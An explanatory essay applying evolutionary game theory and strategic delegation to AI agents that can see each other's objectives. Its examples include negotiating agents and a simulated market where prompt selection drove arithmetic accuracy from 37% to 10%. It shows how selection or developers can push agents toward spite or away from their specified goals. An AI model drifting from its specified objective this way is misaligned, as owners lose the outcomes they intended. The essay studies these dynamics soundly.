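# How competition and selection shape the objectives of AI agents that can inspect each other's goals

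## What it means for an agent's objective to be visible and to evolve

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps, for example when buying, negotiating or writing code. When two agents interact, the result for each depends on what the other does. Game theory studies such situations, and most of it takes the players' goals as given. A smaller branch studies which goals a population ends up with when some goals make agents more successful and successful agents multiply. The outcome depends heavily on whether the agents can see each other's goals.

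Agents that trade for people already exist. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the AI company had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they would like to buy and sell. Anthropic turned each interview into a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model reads first, and the agents then bargained with no human involved. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

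Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can read each other's instructions before the first offer. In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the buyer hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. Her agent needs that limit to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that has read it will ask for close to $1,000. Suppose another buyer, who values the goods just as highly, has told her agent to refuse anything above $550. A seller's agent that would accept $400 reads this and settles for $550. If other buyers copy the prompts of those who paid least, the prompt with the $550 limit spreads, although none of them wanted an agent that would refuse to pay $600 for goods worth $1,000 to them.

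Erdogan and his co-authors had copies of ten language models trade under one fixed instruction, to maximise their own gains, and varied whether each agent learned nothing about the others' valuations, a ranking of them, or the exact figures. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, going from rankings to exact figures cut the gains of agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 94.6% to 64.1% of the possible total, because agents demanded better prices and fewer pairs traded. In a barter game, the same change lowered GPT-6 Sol's result from 97.7% to 90.8% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Disclosure therefore changed behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. The experiment disclosed only valuations, which are one part of an objective, so the agents did not learn whether the other side was greedy, generous or vindictive.

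### Four things that "goal" can mean

The developer, or the owner who sets the agent up, *wants* something, such as a snowboard at a good price that he will enjoy using. He then *specifies* an objective in a prompt, a written policy or a reward signal for training. The agent *has* an objective, which is whatever it actually tries to maximise when it chooses; economists call this its subjective utility or its preferences. That objective's *fitness* is the material success (in money, customers or test scores) that determines how often it gets copied into further agents.

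Any two of these can differ. One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but his interview, which took less than ten minutes, had evidently not conveyed that he didn't need a second board. What he had specified therefore differed from what he wanted.

It is harder to observe whether an agent has adopted the objective it was given. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. After accounting for the higher asking prices these participants had set, Anthropic found that the instruction had no significant effect on what their goods sold for, and aggressive buyers paid no less. The company doubts that poor instruction-following explains this, because another agent spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked. The instruction to bargain hard may have changed only the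 agents' tone, or it may have changed their objective without getting them better prices, and sale prices alone cannot show which happened.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the gap between an agent's objective and its fitness. Twenty copies of one model, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In another market, writing was free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no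 feedback and had no memory, so none of them can have been aiming at profit. In the first market, prompts that led to short working outlasted the others, and correct answers became rarer because the agents wrote less of the working needed to reach them.

*Drift from specification* means a lasting difference between the objective that agents come to have and the one the developer specified. The second snowboard is not an example, since an agent can follow a poor specification faithfully. Neither is a negotiator that pursues the right objective badly. The arithmetic agents are a less clear case, because the experiment tracked their prompts and behaviour but could not show what they were trying to maximise.

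### The base game

Working out what selection does to objectives takes an interaction simple enough to solve. A standard one comes from the economists Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use it as their running example. Two agents each pick a number a at the same moment. Agent i, facing agent j, earns

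uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here m is a positive constant, which can be set to 1. The number κ (kappa) is the effect of the other agent's action on one's own earnings, and is positive if the action helps and negative if it hurts. A *base game* is an interaction whose payoffs determine fitness.

With κ = −1, the formula becomes aᵢ(1 − aᵢ − aⱼ), which describes two firms sharing a market. Each a is the quantity a firm offers for sale. The price falls as the total quantity rises, and 1 − aᵢ − aⱼ is the profit on each unit.

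A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If the rival brings aⱼ, a firm earns the most by bringing (1 − aⱼ)/2. Both firms do this only when each brings 1/3. The profit per unit is then also 1/3, so each firm earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

Both firms would earn more if they acted as one. They would choose the a that maximises a(1 − 2a), which is 1/4 each, and each would earn 1/8, or 0.125. But this outcome is not stable on its own, because a firm whose rival brings 1/4 does best by bringing 3/8. It then earns 0.141, and its rival's earnings drop to 0.094.

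Under the rule (1 − aⱼ)/2, the more the rival brings, the less a firm wants to bring. Economists call actions like these *strategic substitutes*. When κ is positive, the best reply rises with the other's action, and the actions are *strategic complements*. Bester and Güth found that this difference determines whether selection favours altruism or self-interest.

So far both firms care only about their own earnings. We can give them other objectives by having agent i maximise uᵢ + αuⱼ, where α is the weight it puts on the other's payoff. An agent with α = 0 is an egoist. A positive α is *altruism*, or valuing the other's gain for its own sake. A negative α is *spite*, or valuing the other's loss for its own sake and being willing to give up some earnings to cause it. Both words describe motives here, though biologists often use them for the effects of behaviour on fitness. Two agents with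 α = 1 count both payoffs equally and settle on 1/4 each, the best joint outcome.

Objectives need not fit this formula. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) allows for a type whose only objective is to play a particular action, whatever it earns.

A *commitment*, finally, is a disposition, known to others, to act in a certain way even when acting otherwise would then leave the agent better off. Retaliation is the textbook case, because hitting back cannot undo the harm and usually leaves the retaliator worse off. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) argued that agents with an incentive to retaliate can nevertheless be more successful than those without one.

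### Fast choices, slow copying

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 that economists stop taking preferences as given and treat them as the product of evolution. They illustrated the idea with a small game in which players knew each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity turned out to be stable. Güth and Kliemt (1998) gave the approach its name in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*. Parts of the idea are older. In their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) name Gary Becker and Robert Frank among the pioneers. They also see the early results as confirming Thomas Schelling's 1960 remark that binding oneself can be a strategic advantage.

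The approach models two processes, one fast and one slow. In the fast process, agents meet, see each other's objectives, and reach a Nash equilibrium in which each does the best it can by its own objective, given what the others do. In the slow process, objectives whose agents earned more in the base game gain a larger share of the next population, regardless of how the agents themselves valued the outcome. The agents then play again. For the trading agents, the fast process is an afternoon of offers and counteroffers, and the slow process is owners rewriting their prompts over the following months.

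In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt use a game of trust to show that the payoffs guiding an agent's choices can differ from those that determine selection. The first player can decline to trust the second, in which case the first gets some amount s between 0 and 1 and the second gets 0. If the first player does trust the second, the second can either reward the trust (1 for the first player, r for the second, with r below 1) or exploit it (0 for the first, 1 for the second). If the second player has a conscience, exploitation feels worse to it by an amount g. With r = 0.6 and g = 0.5, exploiting feels like 0.5 and rewarding like 0.6, so the second player rewards the trust. Selection depends only on material payoffs, and the second player's is 0.4 lower than if it had exploited the trust.

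But a first player who can see which agents have a conscience will trust only those that do, so an agent with a conscience earns 0.6 and an agent without one earns nothing. If the conscience is hidden, it becomes a disadvantage, because whenever the first player takes the risk of trusting, an agent without a conscience earns 1 and an agent with one earns 0.6.

The theory's test for which objectives last comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price, who introduced it in 1973. The test adds a few mutants with a different trait to a population in which everyone has the same trait, then compares average earnings. The resident trait is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every mutant trait, residents earn more than mutants as long as the mutants are rare enough. This happens when mutants earn less than residents do against residents, who make up nearly everyone they meet. It also happens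 when both earn the same against residents, but residents earn more against mutants than mutants earn against each other.

Suppose first that the trait is a quantity, fixed in advance, that an agent brings to the two-firm market. A population that brings 1/4 is not stable, because a mutant bringing 3/8 earns 0.141 against residents, who earn 0.125 among themselves. A population that brings 1/3 is stable, because any other quantity earns less than 0.111 against it (a mutant bringing 1/4 gets 0.104). This is the direct approach, in which selection acts on actions. As Alger and Weibull point out, it always leads to behaviour indistinguishable from that of agents maximising their own material payoff. If selection only worked this way, we would have little reason to expect it to produce spite or altruism.

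Selection on a visible objective differs from selection on a quantity only because residents read a mutant's objective and adjust their behaviour, whereas they don't respond to a mutant quantity. This adjustment may benefit the mutant more than its unusual behaviour harms it. Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature that pure self-interest does well when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, but that evolution destabilises it "in virtually all games" when everyone knows everyone's preferences.

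### How an AI objective could be seen, and how it could be copied

The theory requires that others can learn an agent's objective and that the objective can spread. Candidate mechanisms for both are easy to name, but it is uncertain how well anyone can read a real AI system's goals, and researchers disagree about how strongly selection acts on such systems.

A developer may publish the specification that it trains its model to follow. Agents on a shared platform may have access to each other's prompts or exchange source code. In the games of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each language-model agent submits a program that plays for it, and every program receives its opponent's code as an input before it moves. The code shows how the program will act, but a reader may not be able to work out its objective from that. Agents may also infer each other's objectives from their track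 records. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify their assumption of visible objectives with older results showing that players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs correctly learn to predict each other accurately under certain conditions.

An objective can be copied when a developer trains the next model on the transcripts of agents that scored well, or when prompts are reused, as in the arithmetic market. Customers can also leave one agent for another, so that fewer running agents have the objective of the one they left.

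The route also determines what counts as fitness. In training, fitness is the score. Where customers can switch agents, it is whatever customers notice, which may not be how much money the agent makes or saves them. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, each participant randomly got either the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, sellers with the larger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Yet of the 28 people who had the larger model in one mixed market and the smaller in the other, 11 preferred the bundle of trades the smaller model made for them.

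## How a visible objective changes what other agents do

An agent whose objective departs from fitness will sometimes choose an action that earns less than the best one available. This shortfall is the departure's *direct loss*. If other agents can see the objective, the departure also changes how they act, and the resulting gain or loss to the agent is its *indirect effect*.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in nearly all smooth games, some departure from maximizing one's own payoff brings an indirect gain larger than its direct loss. The two-firm market (the base game with κ = −1) shows why.

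### Why a small departure costs so little

Two egoistic firms bring 1/3 each and earn 1/9 each. Suppose one firm has a slightly different objective, which leads it to bring 1/3 + d. If its rival still brings 1/3, the profit per unit falls to 1/3 − d, and the firm earns

(1/3 + d)(1/3 − d) = 1/9 − d²

The direct cost is d². For d = 0.01 that is 0.0001, or about a thousandth of the firm's earnings. The cost is small because 1/3 was the best reply to 1/3, so the firm's earnings peak there, and the curve is almost flat near its peak. Economists call such a cost *second-order*, meaning that a departure one tenth the size costs one hundredth as much.

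However, a rival that sees the objective expects the larger quantity, and its best reply is to bring d/2 less than before. This raises the firm's profit per unit by d/2, and since the firm sells about 1/3 of a unit, it gains about d/6. The gain is *first-order*, meaning that a departure one tenth the size still yields one tenth of the gain. For d = 0.01 the gain is about 17 times the direct cost, and for d = 0.001 it is about 167 times. The flat peak does not make this gain small, because the peak is only with respect to the firm's own quantity, and the firm always earns more when its rival brings less.

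With both effects included, the firm earns 1/9 + d/6 − d²/2. Its earnings rise until d reaches 1/6, where it brings 1/2 and earns 0.125, and then fall. At d = 1/3 it earns 1/9 again, and beyond that it would earn more as an egoist.

An egoistic firm can't get the same result by announcing that it will bring more. Suppose it announces 0.4 and the rival, believing this, brings 0.3. The egoistic firm then does best by bringing 0.35, which earns 0.1225 instead of 0.12. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. But a firm that also values its rival's losses may prefer 0.4 to 0.35. If the rival can see that objective, its best response is to bring 0.3. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe this as exploiting the egoist's rationality, since the egoistic rival gives way only because it responds sensibly to what it sees.

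### Deriving the stable weight

The departure that is most profitable for a single firm among egoists could not become the norm, because the profit per unit would be zero if both firms brought 1/2 to market. Selection can sustain a weight on the other firm, α, only if no rare mutant with a different weight could do better once everyone else has α.

The derivation starts with what an agent does when its objective is uᵢ + αᵢuⱼ. With m = 1, the parts of this objective that depend on the agent's own action add up to

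aᵢ(1 + κ(1 + αᵢ)aⱼ − aᵢ)

For a given aⱼ, this is largest when

aᵢ = 1/2 + [κ(1 + αᵢ)/2] aⱼ

The term in square brackets is the agent's *reaction slope*, which is how much it changes its own action when the other agent's action rises by one unit. An egoist in the two-firm market has a slope of −1/2. Altruism makes the slope steeper, whatever the sign of κ, and mild spite makes it flatter.

Now put one mutant into a population in which everyone has the weight α, and call the residents' reaction slope r. If the mutant's objective leads it to raise its action by a tiny amount, the resident it meets changes its own action by r times that amount. Per unit of increase, the mutant's earnings change by

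(1 + κaⱼ − 2aᵢ) + κaᵢr

The bracket is the direct effect and κaᵢr is the indirect effect. The mutant earns the most when the two cancel out.

The mutant does not choose its action by this calculation, though. It chooses what is best by its own objective, which means that 1 + κaⱼ − 2aᵢ + αᵢκaⱼ = 0. The direct effect is therefore −αᵢκaⱼ. Substituting this, the most successful mutant is one for which

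αᵢκaⱼ = κaᵢr

A population is stable when its own weight is already the most successful one. Mutant and resident then have the same weight and take the same action, so aᵢ = aⱼ, and everything cancels except

α = r

The stable weight α that an agent places on the other's payoff equals the reaction slope r. To earn the most, an agent would have to account for how the other's response to its action affects its own payoff, at the rate r. It ignores this effect because it takes the other's action as given, but it does count its action's effect on the other's payoff, at the rate α. When α equals r, the agent chooses the same action as it would if it accounted for the other's response.

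The slope itself depends on α, so the last step is to solve α = κ(1 + α)/2. The answer is

α = κ/(2 − κ)

Bester and Güth found the positive half of this result. Their model allowed agents to be altruistic or egoistic but not spiteful, so substitutes led to egoism. According to Alger and Weibull, the economists Bolle and Possajennikov pointed out this restriction in 2000, and without it, substitutes lead to spite instead.

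### A market that makes agents spiteful

In the two-firm market κ is −1, so the stable weight is −1/3. An agent with this weight will give up one unit of its own earnings if doing so reduces its rival's earnings by more than three units.

When one such spiteful agent meets an egoist, it brings 0.4 and the egoist brings 0.3, and the profit per unit is 0.3. The spiteful agent earns 0.12 and the egoist 0.09, whereas two egoists would have earned 0.111 each. While spiteful agents are rare, almost every opponent is an egoist, so spiteful agents earn more than egoists do (0.12 against 0.111) and become more common.

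As spite spreads, its advantage disappears. Two spiteful agents bring 0.375 each, the profit per unit drops to 0.25, and each earns 0.094. Every agent is now worse off than in the egoistic population, but no agent can earn more by becoming an egoist again, because an egoist that meets a spiteful agent earns only 0.09, less than the 0.094 that spiteful agents earn from each other. Selection depends on how an agent's earnings compare with those of its current competitors, so the population's higher past earnings don't affect the result.

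A population can also become more spiteful than is stable. In an example from *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022), two people fish in the same lake, with m = 10 and κ = −0.5. Egoists each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A mutant that puts a weight of −0.5 on the other person's earnings raises its effort to 4.52, the egoist it meets cuts back to 3.87, and the mutant earns 16.02. The gain is less than 0.2% because the mutant's extra effort directly lowers its earnings by almost as much as the egoist's cutback raises them. If everyone had this weight, each would earn 14.8, but an egoist among them would earn 15.0, so egoists would start to spread. The stable weight in this game is −0.2.

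### A market that makes agents altruistic

With κ = 0.5, each agent's effort raises the return on the other's, as in a joint project. Two egoists each choose an effort of 2/3 and earn 0.444. The stable weight on the other agent's payoff is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and two agents with that weight each choose 3/4 and earn 0.469.

A rare altruist in a large, randomly matched population almost never meets another altruist, so it has to succeed against egoists. Alger and Weibull stress that its success therefore does not come from altruists helping each other. When it meets an egoist, it chooses an effort of 0.727, and the egoist, whose effort now yields more, raises its own from 0.667 to 0.682. The altruist earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 that egoists earn among themselves.

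The egoist in this pair earns 0.465, more than the altruist does. Altruism still spreads, because few egoists meet an altruist while altruists are rare. Egoists can't come back once altruists are common, because an egoist earns 0.465 in nearly every encounter while the altruists around it earn 0.469.

The following values come from the formula and the base game's payoffs, with m = 1. The last column gives the most that two agents can earn if they choose the same action, which is also what two agents with α = 1 earn.

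| κ | Stable α | Two egoists earn, each | Two agents with the stable α earn, each | Joint best, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.33 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.826 | 1.994 | 2.500 |

DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the stable weight α approaches 1 as κ does, and conclude that the stable population approaches the efficient outcome. But its earnings move further from that outcome. Agents with the stable weight earn 1 − κ²/4 of the joint best, which is 94% at κ = 0.5 but falls towards 75% as κ nears 1. Altruism still raises earnings a great deal when κ is near 1, because egoists would earn hardly any of the joint best.

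### Why the reaction slope sets the sign

In the base game, the sign of κ determines both whether one agent's action helps or harms the other and whether the other responds by doing more or less. In general, though, whether agents help or harm each other does not determine whether selection favours altruism or spite. In a shared project to which both agents contribute, for example, the agents help each other, but selection does not favour altruism.

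Suppose two agents give x and y to the project, for a total of G = x + y. Each gets a benefit of G − G²/2, so further contributions matter less as the total grows, and giving x lowers the giver's payoff by x²/2. Each contribution helps the other agent, but an egoist's best reply to y is to give (1 − y)/2. Contributions are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one agent gives, the less the other wants to give.

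Two egoists give 1/3 each and earn 0.389. An agent that puts a weight of −1/3 on the other's payoff gives only 0.25, because part of the benefit of giving more would go to the other. An egoist that can see this weight gives 0.375 to make up part of the shortfall. The spiteful agent then earns 0.398 and the egoist 0.359. The stable weight is about −0.38, and when every agent has it, each earns only 0.362. Alger (2010), in *Public Goods Games, Altruism, and Evolution*, also found spite to be stable in a one-shot public goods game when pairs form completely at random.

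The sign of α has to match the sign of the reaction slope, whether an agent's action helps or harms the other. Relabeling the actions shows why. If we count what each agent withholds instead of what it gives, the action now harms the other agent instead of helping it, though the situation is the same. The slope keeps its sign: if one agent withholds more, the other withholds less. Only the slope describes how the agents respond to each other regardless of the label.

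*A generalization of Hamilton's rule* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) extends the rule above beyond this family of games. When objectives are visible and agents are matched at random, a stable weight must be negative if actions are strategic substitutes, positive if they are complements, and zero if neither agent's action changes what the other wants to do. This result requires payoffs that vary smoothly with the actions, and a single equilibrium for every pair of weights. Under Hamilton's rule, which comes from biology, helping evolves if the fitness the helper loses is less than the fitness the recipient gains multiplied by how closely the two are related. That rule predicts that unrelated agents have no concern for each other. Alger and Weibull predict less cooperation than Hamilton's rule does for substitutes and more for complements, because selection acts on a disposition that others respond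 to.

In their later survey, Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with food gathering and hunting. If food is scarce, one person's gathering leaves less nearby for others and makes their effort less worthwhile. Hunting big game takes a team, and each hunter's effort makes the others' more productive. They suggest that selection could sustain more altruism among hunters than among gatherers, but they offer this as an example of the theory, without data on actual populations.

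Most agents take part in more than one kind of interaction and may have to use a single weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two versions of the base game, and penalized agents for keeping a separate rule for each. When half of the games had κ = −0.5 and the other half had κ = 0.5, the population became altruistic, probably because the formula gives 1/3 for κ = 0.5 and only −1/5 for κ = −0.5, and because more is at stake in the game with κ = 0.5. In another simulation, the two values were −0.75 and 0.05. Even a small share of games with κ = −0.75 made the population spiteful in both versions, and raising that share above roughly 10% made little further difference.

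### Motives and rules

In the base game, α affects behaviour only through the reaction slope. Suppose an agent has no concern for its rival but follows the rule "bring 1/2, minus a third of whatever the other brings". It acts exactly like an agent with a weight of −1/3, so a rival that knows the rule responds to it as it would to that agent. The rule-follower and the weighted agent therefore earn the same, and selection on earnings favours neither.

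Alger points out that biologists studying negotiation derived almost the same mathematics without mentioning objectives. In their models, an animal inherits a response rule with a starting level and a slope, and two animals adjust to each other in turn until their actions settle. This rule has the same form as the best reply of an agent with weight α, but in the biologists' models both the starting level and the slope can evolve, whereas α changes only the slope.

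The result therefore applies to AI agents even when others don't know what they value, as long as others can predict how they will respond. But if a population of trading agents came to behave as the formula predicts, that behaviour alone would not show that they had come to want others to lose.

### How general the result is

Heifetz and colleagues asked whether egoism survives in any broad class of games. They let each agent maximise

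uᵢ + B(aᵢ, aⱼ, τ)

where B is some distortion of the agent's true payoff and τ is its degree. At τ = 0 the distortion vanishes and the agent maximises its fitness. Choosing B = τuⱼ gives altruism and spite, but B can also represent a concern for status or overconfidence.

Heifetz and colleagues generalise the calculation with d. When τ moves slightly away from zero, the agent's fitness changes through its own action and through the other agent's. The change through its own action is zero to first order, because a fitness-maximiser in equilibrium is already choosing the action that maximises its fitness. The change through the other's action is zero only if the other does not respond, or if its response does not affect the agent's fitness. They proved that such cases are exceptional. In the base game, κ = 0 is one such case, and it no longer holds if κ changes even slightly.

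From this they concluded that, for almost every combination of game and distortion, some non-zero degree of the distortion makes an agent more successful against an undistorted opponent. They also concluded that, for almost every such combination, a population that starts with every degree represented will not converge to fitness-maximising agents whenever types that earn more grow faster than types that earn less.

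The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Actions vary continuously, payoffs and distortions are smooth, and the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of what an agent can do. If an agent can only accept or refuse an offer, a slight change in its objective may leave every choice as it was, so the other side has nothing to respond to.
- Agents see each other's objectives and play an equilibrium given what they see. An agent that takes the same action whatever it sees gives a mutant nothing to gain from an unusual objective.
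- The set of games and distortions under consideration is rich enough that a small adjustment can remove an exceptional case. "Almost every" refers to such a set, so any particular game may still be an exception.

The theorem also does not determine how large the departure will be. With κ = −0.01, the stable weight on the other is about −0.005, which satisfies the theorem but would be hard to notice in practice. The theorem does not show that the population settles anywhere either, because the proof only rules out one place where it might.

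The direction of distortion that helps an agent depends on the game and on the kind of distortion. If slight altruism helps, then slight spite harms, and vice versa. Heifetz and colleagues also analyze agents that misjudge the return on their own actions. An overconfident agent behaves as if each unit of its action earned a little more than it does. In the base game with m = 1, the stable bias is about 0.053 for κ = −0.5 and about 0.091 for κ = 0.5. The bias is positive in both games, although the stable weight on the other agent's payoff is negative in one and positive in the other.

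Overconfidence always makes an agent do more. With κ = −0.5, the other agent responds by doing less, which benefits the overconfident agent because the other's action harms it. With κ = 0.5, the other agent responds by doing more, which benefits the overconfident agent because the other's action helps it. The rule that substitutes favour spite and complements favour altruism therefore applies specifically to objectives that put a weight on the other's payoff. Alger considers it an open question whether similar patterns hold for other classes of objectives, and the predictions change again if any objective can arise.

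To predict how a population of agents will change, we therefore need to know which changes to their objectives actually occur. Where owners copy and rewrite prompts, these changes come from how people or language models happen to reword an instruction. Rewording may often make an agent slightly too eager to sell, but may never make it slightly more spiteful.

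## Developers who choose a visible objective for strategic reasons

Competition can produce spiteful or generous objectives without any selection. A developer who knows that rival agents will read its agent's objective can predict their responses and specify whichever objective leads to the best result. The agent may then follow its instructions perfectly, but the developer has deliberately given it an objective that differs from the developer's own.

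Economists studied this problem in the 1980s, with company owners in place of developers and managers in place of agents. They call it *strategic delegation*, which means giving a delegate an objective that differs from one's own in order to change how others behave. John Vickers published a model of it in 1985, and Steven Sklivas published another in 1987. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) model owners who care only about profit. When managers know each other's contracts, these owners almost never tell them to maximise profit.

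### Paying managers for sales

In this model an owner rewards its manager for

w × profit + (1 − w) × sales revenue

With w = 1, the manager maximises profit. Revenue excludes costs, so a manager with a lower w acts as if each unit cost w times its actual cost.

Suppose two firms sell the same good, the price is 2 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1 to make. The profit per unit is then 1 minus the total quantity, as in the two-firm market described earlier. If both managers maximise profit, each firm again sells 1/3 and earns 1/9.

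If one owner sets w = 0.75, its manager brings 1/2 to market, which is again the most profitable quantity against a profit-maximising rival that anticipates it. The owner's firm earns 0.125 and the rival earns 0.0625.

But the rival owner can do the same. When both owners choose their contracts at the same time, each settles on w = 0.8. Their managers each bring 0.4 to market, and each firm earns 0.08. The table gives one owner's profit for each pair of contracts.

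| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager has w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own manager maximises profit** | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| **Own manager has w = 0.8** | 0.124 | 0.080 |

An owner earns more by rewarding sales whatever the rival does, but when both owners do so, they each earn less than if neither had. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 1.33 to 1.20.

An owner with no competitors sets w = 1 because there is nobody to influence. Fershtman and Judd show that w also approaches 1 as the number of firms grows without limit. With ten firms in this market, w would be about 0.91.

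If demand were certain, both owners could order their managers to bring a fixed quantity of 1/3, and neither could gain from a sales bonus, because the rival's manager would not react to it. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners write contracts before they know the state of the market. Owners then want managers who can adapt to the market, and such managers can also adapt to a rival's contract.

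### Why price competition makes delegates softer

The direction reverses when firms sell differentiated products and choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose each firm sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit again costs 1 to produce. Managers who maximise profit charge 1.333, and each firm earns 0.111.

If one manager charges more, the other does best to raise its own price by a quarter as much, which sends some customers back to the first firm. An owner therefore wants a manager who is known to be reluctant to cut prices. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, w is above 1, so managers lose pay for sales. With these numbers, w is about 1.045, prices rise to 1.364, and each firm earns 0.116. If the two firms set prices together, each could earn at most 0.125.

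Quantities in the first market are strategic substitutes and prices in the second are strategic complements, so the sign of the reaction slope again determines the direction. Owners who choose quantities would be better off if none of them used these contracts, while owners who choose prices gain from theirs because customers pay more.

### How deliberate choice compares with selection

Two owners who share an objective have no reason to change it if no other available objective earns more against it. Evolutionary stability requires the same thing, apart from its rule for ties, because a rare mutant almost always meets residents. Selection on w in the quantity market would therefore also sustain 0.8. If owners could choose only the weight α that their agents put on the rival's payoff, both would choose −1/3, the stable value derived in the previous section.

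Sales bonuses and spite lead to different quantities, 0.4 and 0.375, because they change a delegate's behaviour in different ways. In both cases each side brings

a = 1/(3 + r)

where r is the slope of the other side's reaction. A sales bonus makes a manager bring more at every level of rival output but leaves the slope at −1/2, which gives 0.4. Spite flattens the slope to −1/3. A spiteful rival gives way less, so there is less to gain from pushing it, and the result is 0.375. The set of objectives that developers can write down, or that copying errors can produce, therefore affects the outcome even when the market stays the same.

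Selection can only spread an objective that some agent already has, but an owner with foresight can choose w = 0.8 immediately if it has correctly estimated demand and its rival's reaction. An owner can earn more if it can publish a binding contract before its rival does. In the quantity market, it would set w = 0.67 and the rival's best response would be 0.83. The owner would then earn 0.083 and the rival 0.056.

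A developer can also rewrite a prompt in minutes, whereas selection needs many rounds of copying. This speed can be a disadvantage, because rivals would have little reason to adapt to the last objective they saw if the developer revised it before every deal. Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption that managers know each other's contracts on the grounds that firms rarely change them, which gives competitors time to learn them.

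Finally, developers can negotiate with each other, unlike a population under selection. The two owners in the table could agree to drop their sales bonuses, and each would then earn 0.111. They would need to check that the agreement was kept, because either owner could then earn 0.124 by breaking it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a procedure modelled on disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. They suggest that AI developers could do this by alternately committing lines of code, though the procedure does not work in every game. Agreements between competitors may also be unlawful. Fershtman and Judd excluded contracts that reward a manager for the rival's profits partly because courts might treat them as a means of collusion.

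### Secret changes and contracts that answer each other

Suppose both owners have published contracts with w = 0.8, and each manager expects the other to bring 0.4. If one owner privately tells its manager to ignore the bonus and maximise profit, the manager brings 0.3 and the firm earns 0.09 instead of 0.08. Both owners can do this, and both can foresee it, so neither has reason to believe the published contracts. If contracts are secret, or if owners can secretly renegotiate them, both managers bring 1/3 again.

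In 1991, Michael Katz found that unobservable contracts have no value as commitments in the simplest case, where owner and delegate have no conflict over effort or risk. Play is then the same as if the owners had acted for themselves. Publishing an AI agent's system prompt therefore works as a commitment only if others can check that the agent runs on that prompt and that its owner has sent it no further instructions. A delegate's disposition may be harder to change in secret than a bonus. Fershtman and Judd mention that a firm can hire people already known for aggressive advertising, and a developer could similarly build its agent on a model with a known temperament.

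Full visibility creates a different problem for prediction. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that when contracts are public and owners may write them freely, delegation can sustain fully cooperative outcomes as well as competitive ones. Suppose each delegate in the quantity market cares only about whether its owner earns at least 0.125. Both can bring 1/4 and succeed. If one owner switches to a manager who brings 3/8, the other's delegate cannot reach its target whatever quantity it brings. That delegate is then indifferent among quantities, so it can threaten to bring 5/8, which would reduce the profit per unit to zero and leave the switching owner with nothing. However, it has no positive reason to carry out the threat.

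Different targets would support different divisions of the profit. Programs that read each other's code can make similar arrangements, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. The prediction of 0.4 each therefore depends on restricting owners to simple contracts based on their own firm's profits and sales.

### Users who mislead their own agents

Choosing an objective strategically does not always require visibility. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their preferences into learning agents that then play a game many times on their behalf. The agents minimise regret, so over time each does about as well as the best single action would have done against what the others actually played. They never read each other's goals or try to reward or punish one another.

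In one example, two firms sell at a price of 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. If both users report this cost truthfully to their agents, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one user reports 3/8 instead, that user's agent learns to produce more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the misreporting firm earns 1/32. When both users choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

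The outcome is the same as with sales bonuses, in a market with half the margin. The reported cost is 20% below the true cost, and a manager with w = 0.8 also acts as if costs were 20% lower. Fershtman and Judd's managers respond to a contract they know about, while these agents respond to the behaviour that a false report produces.

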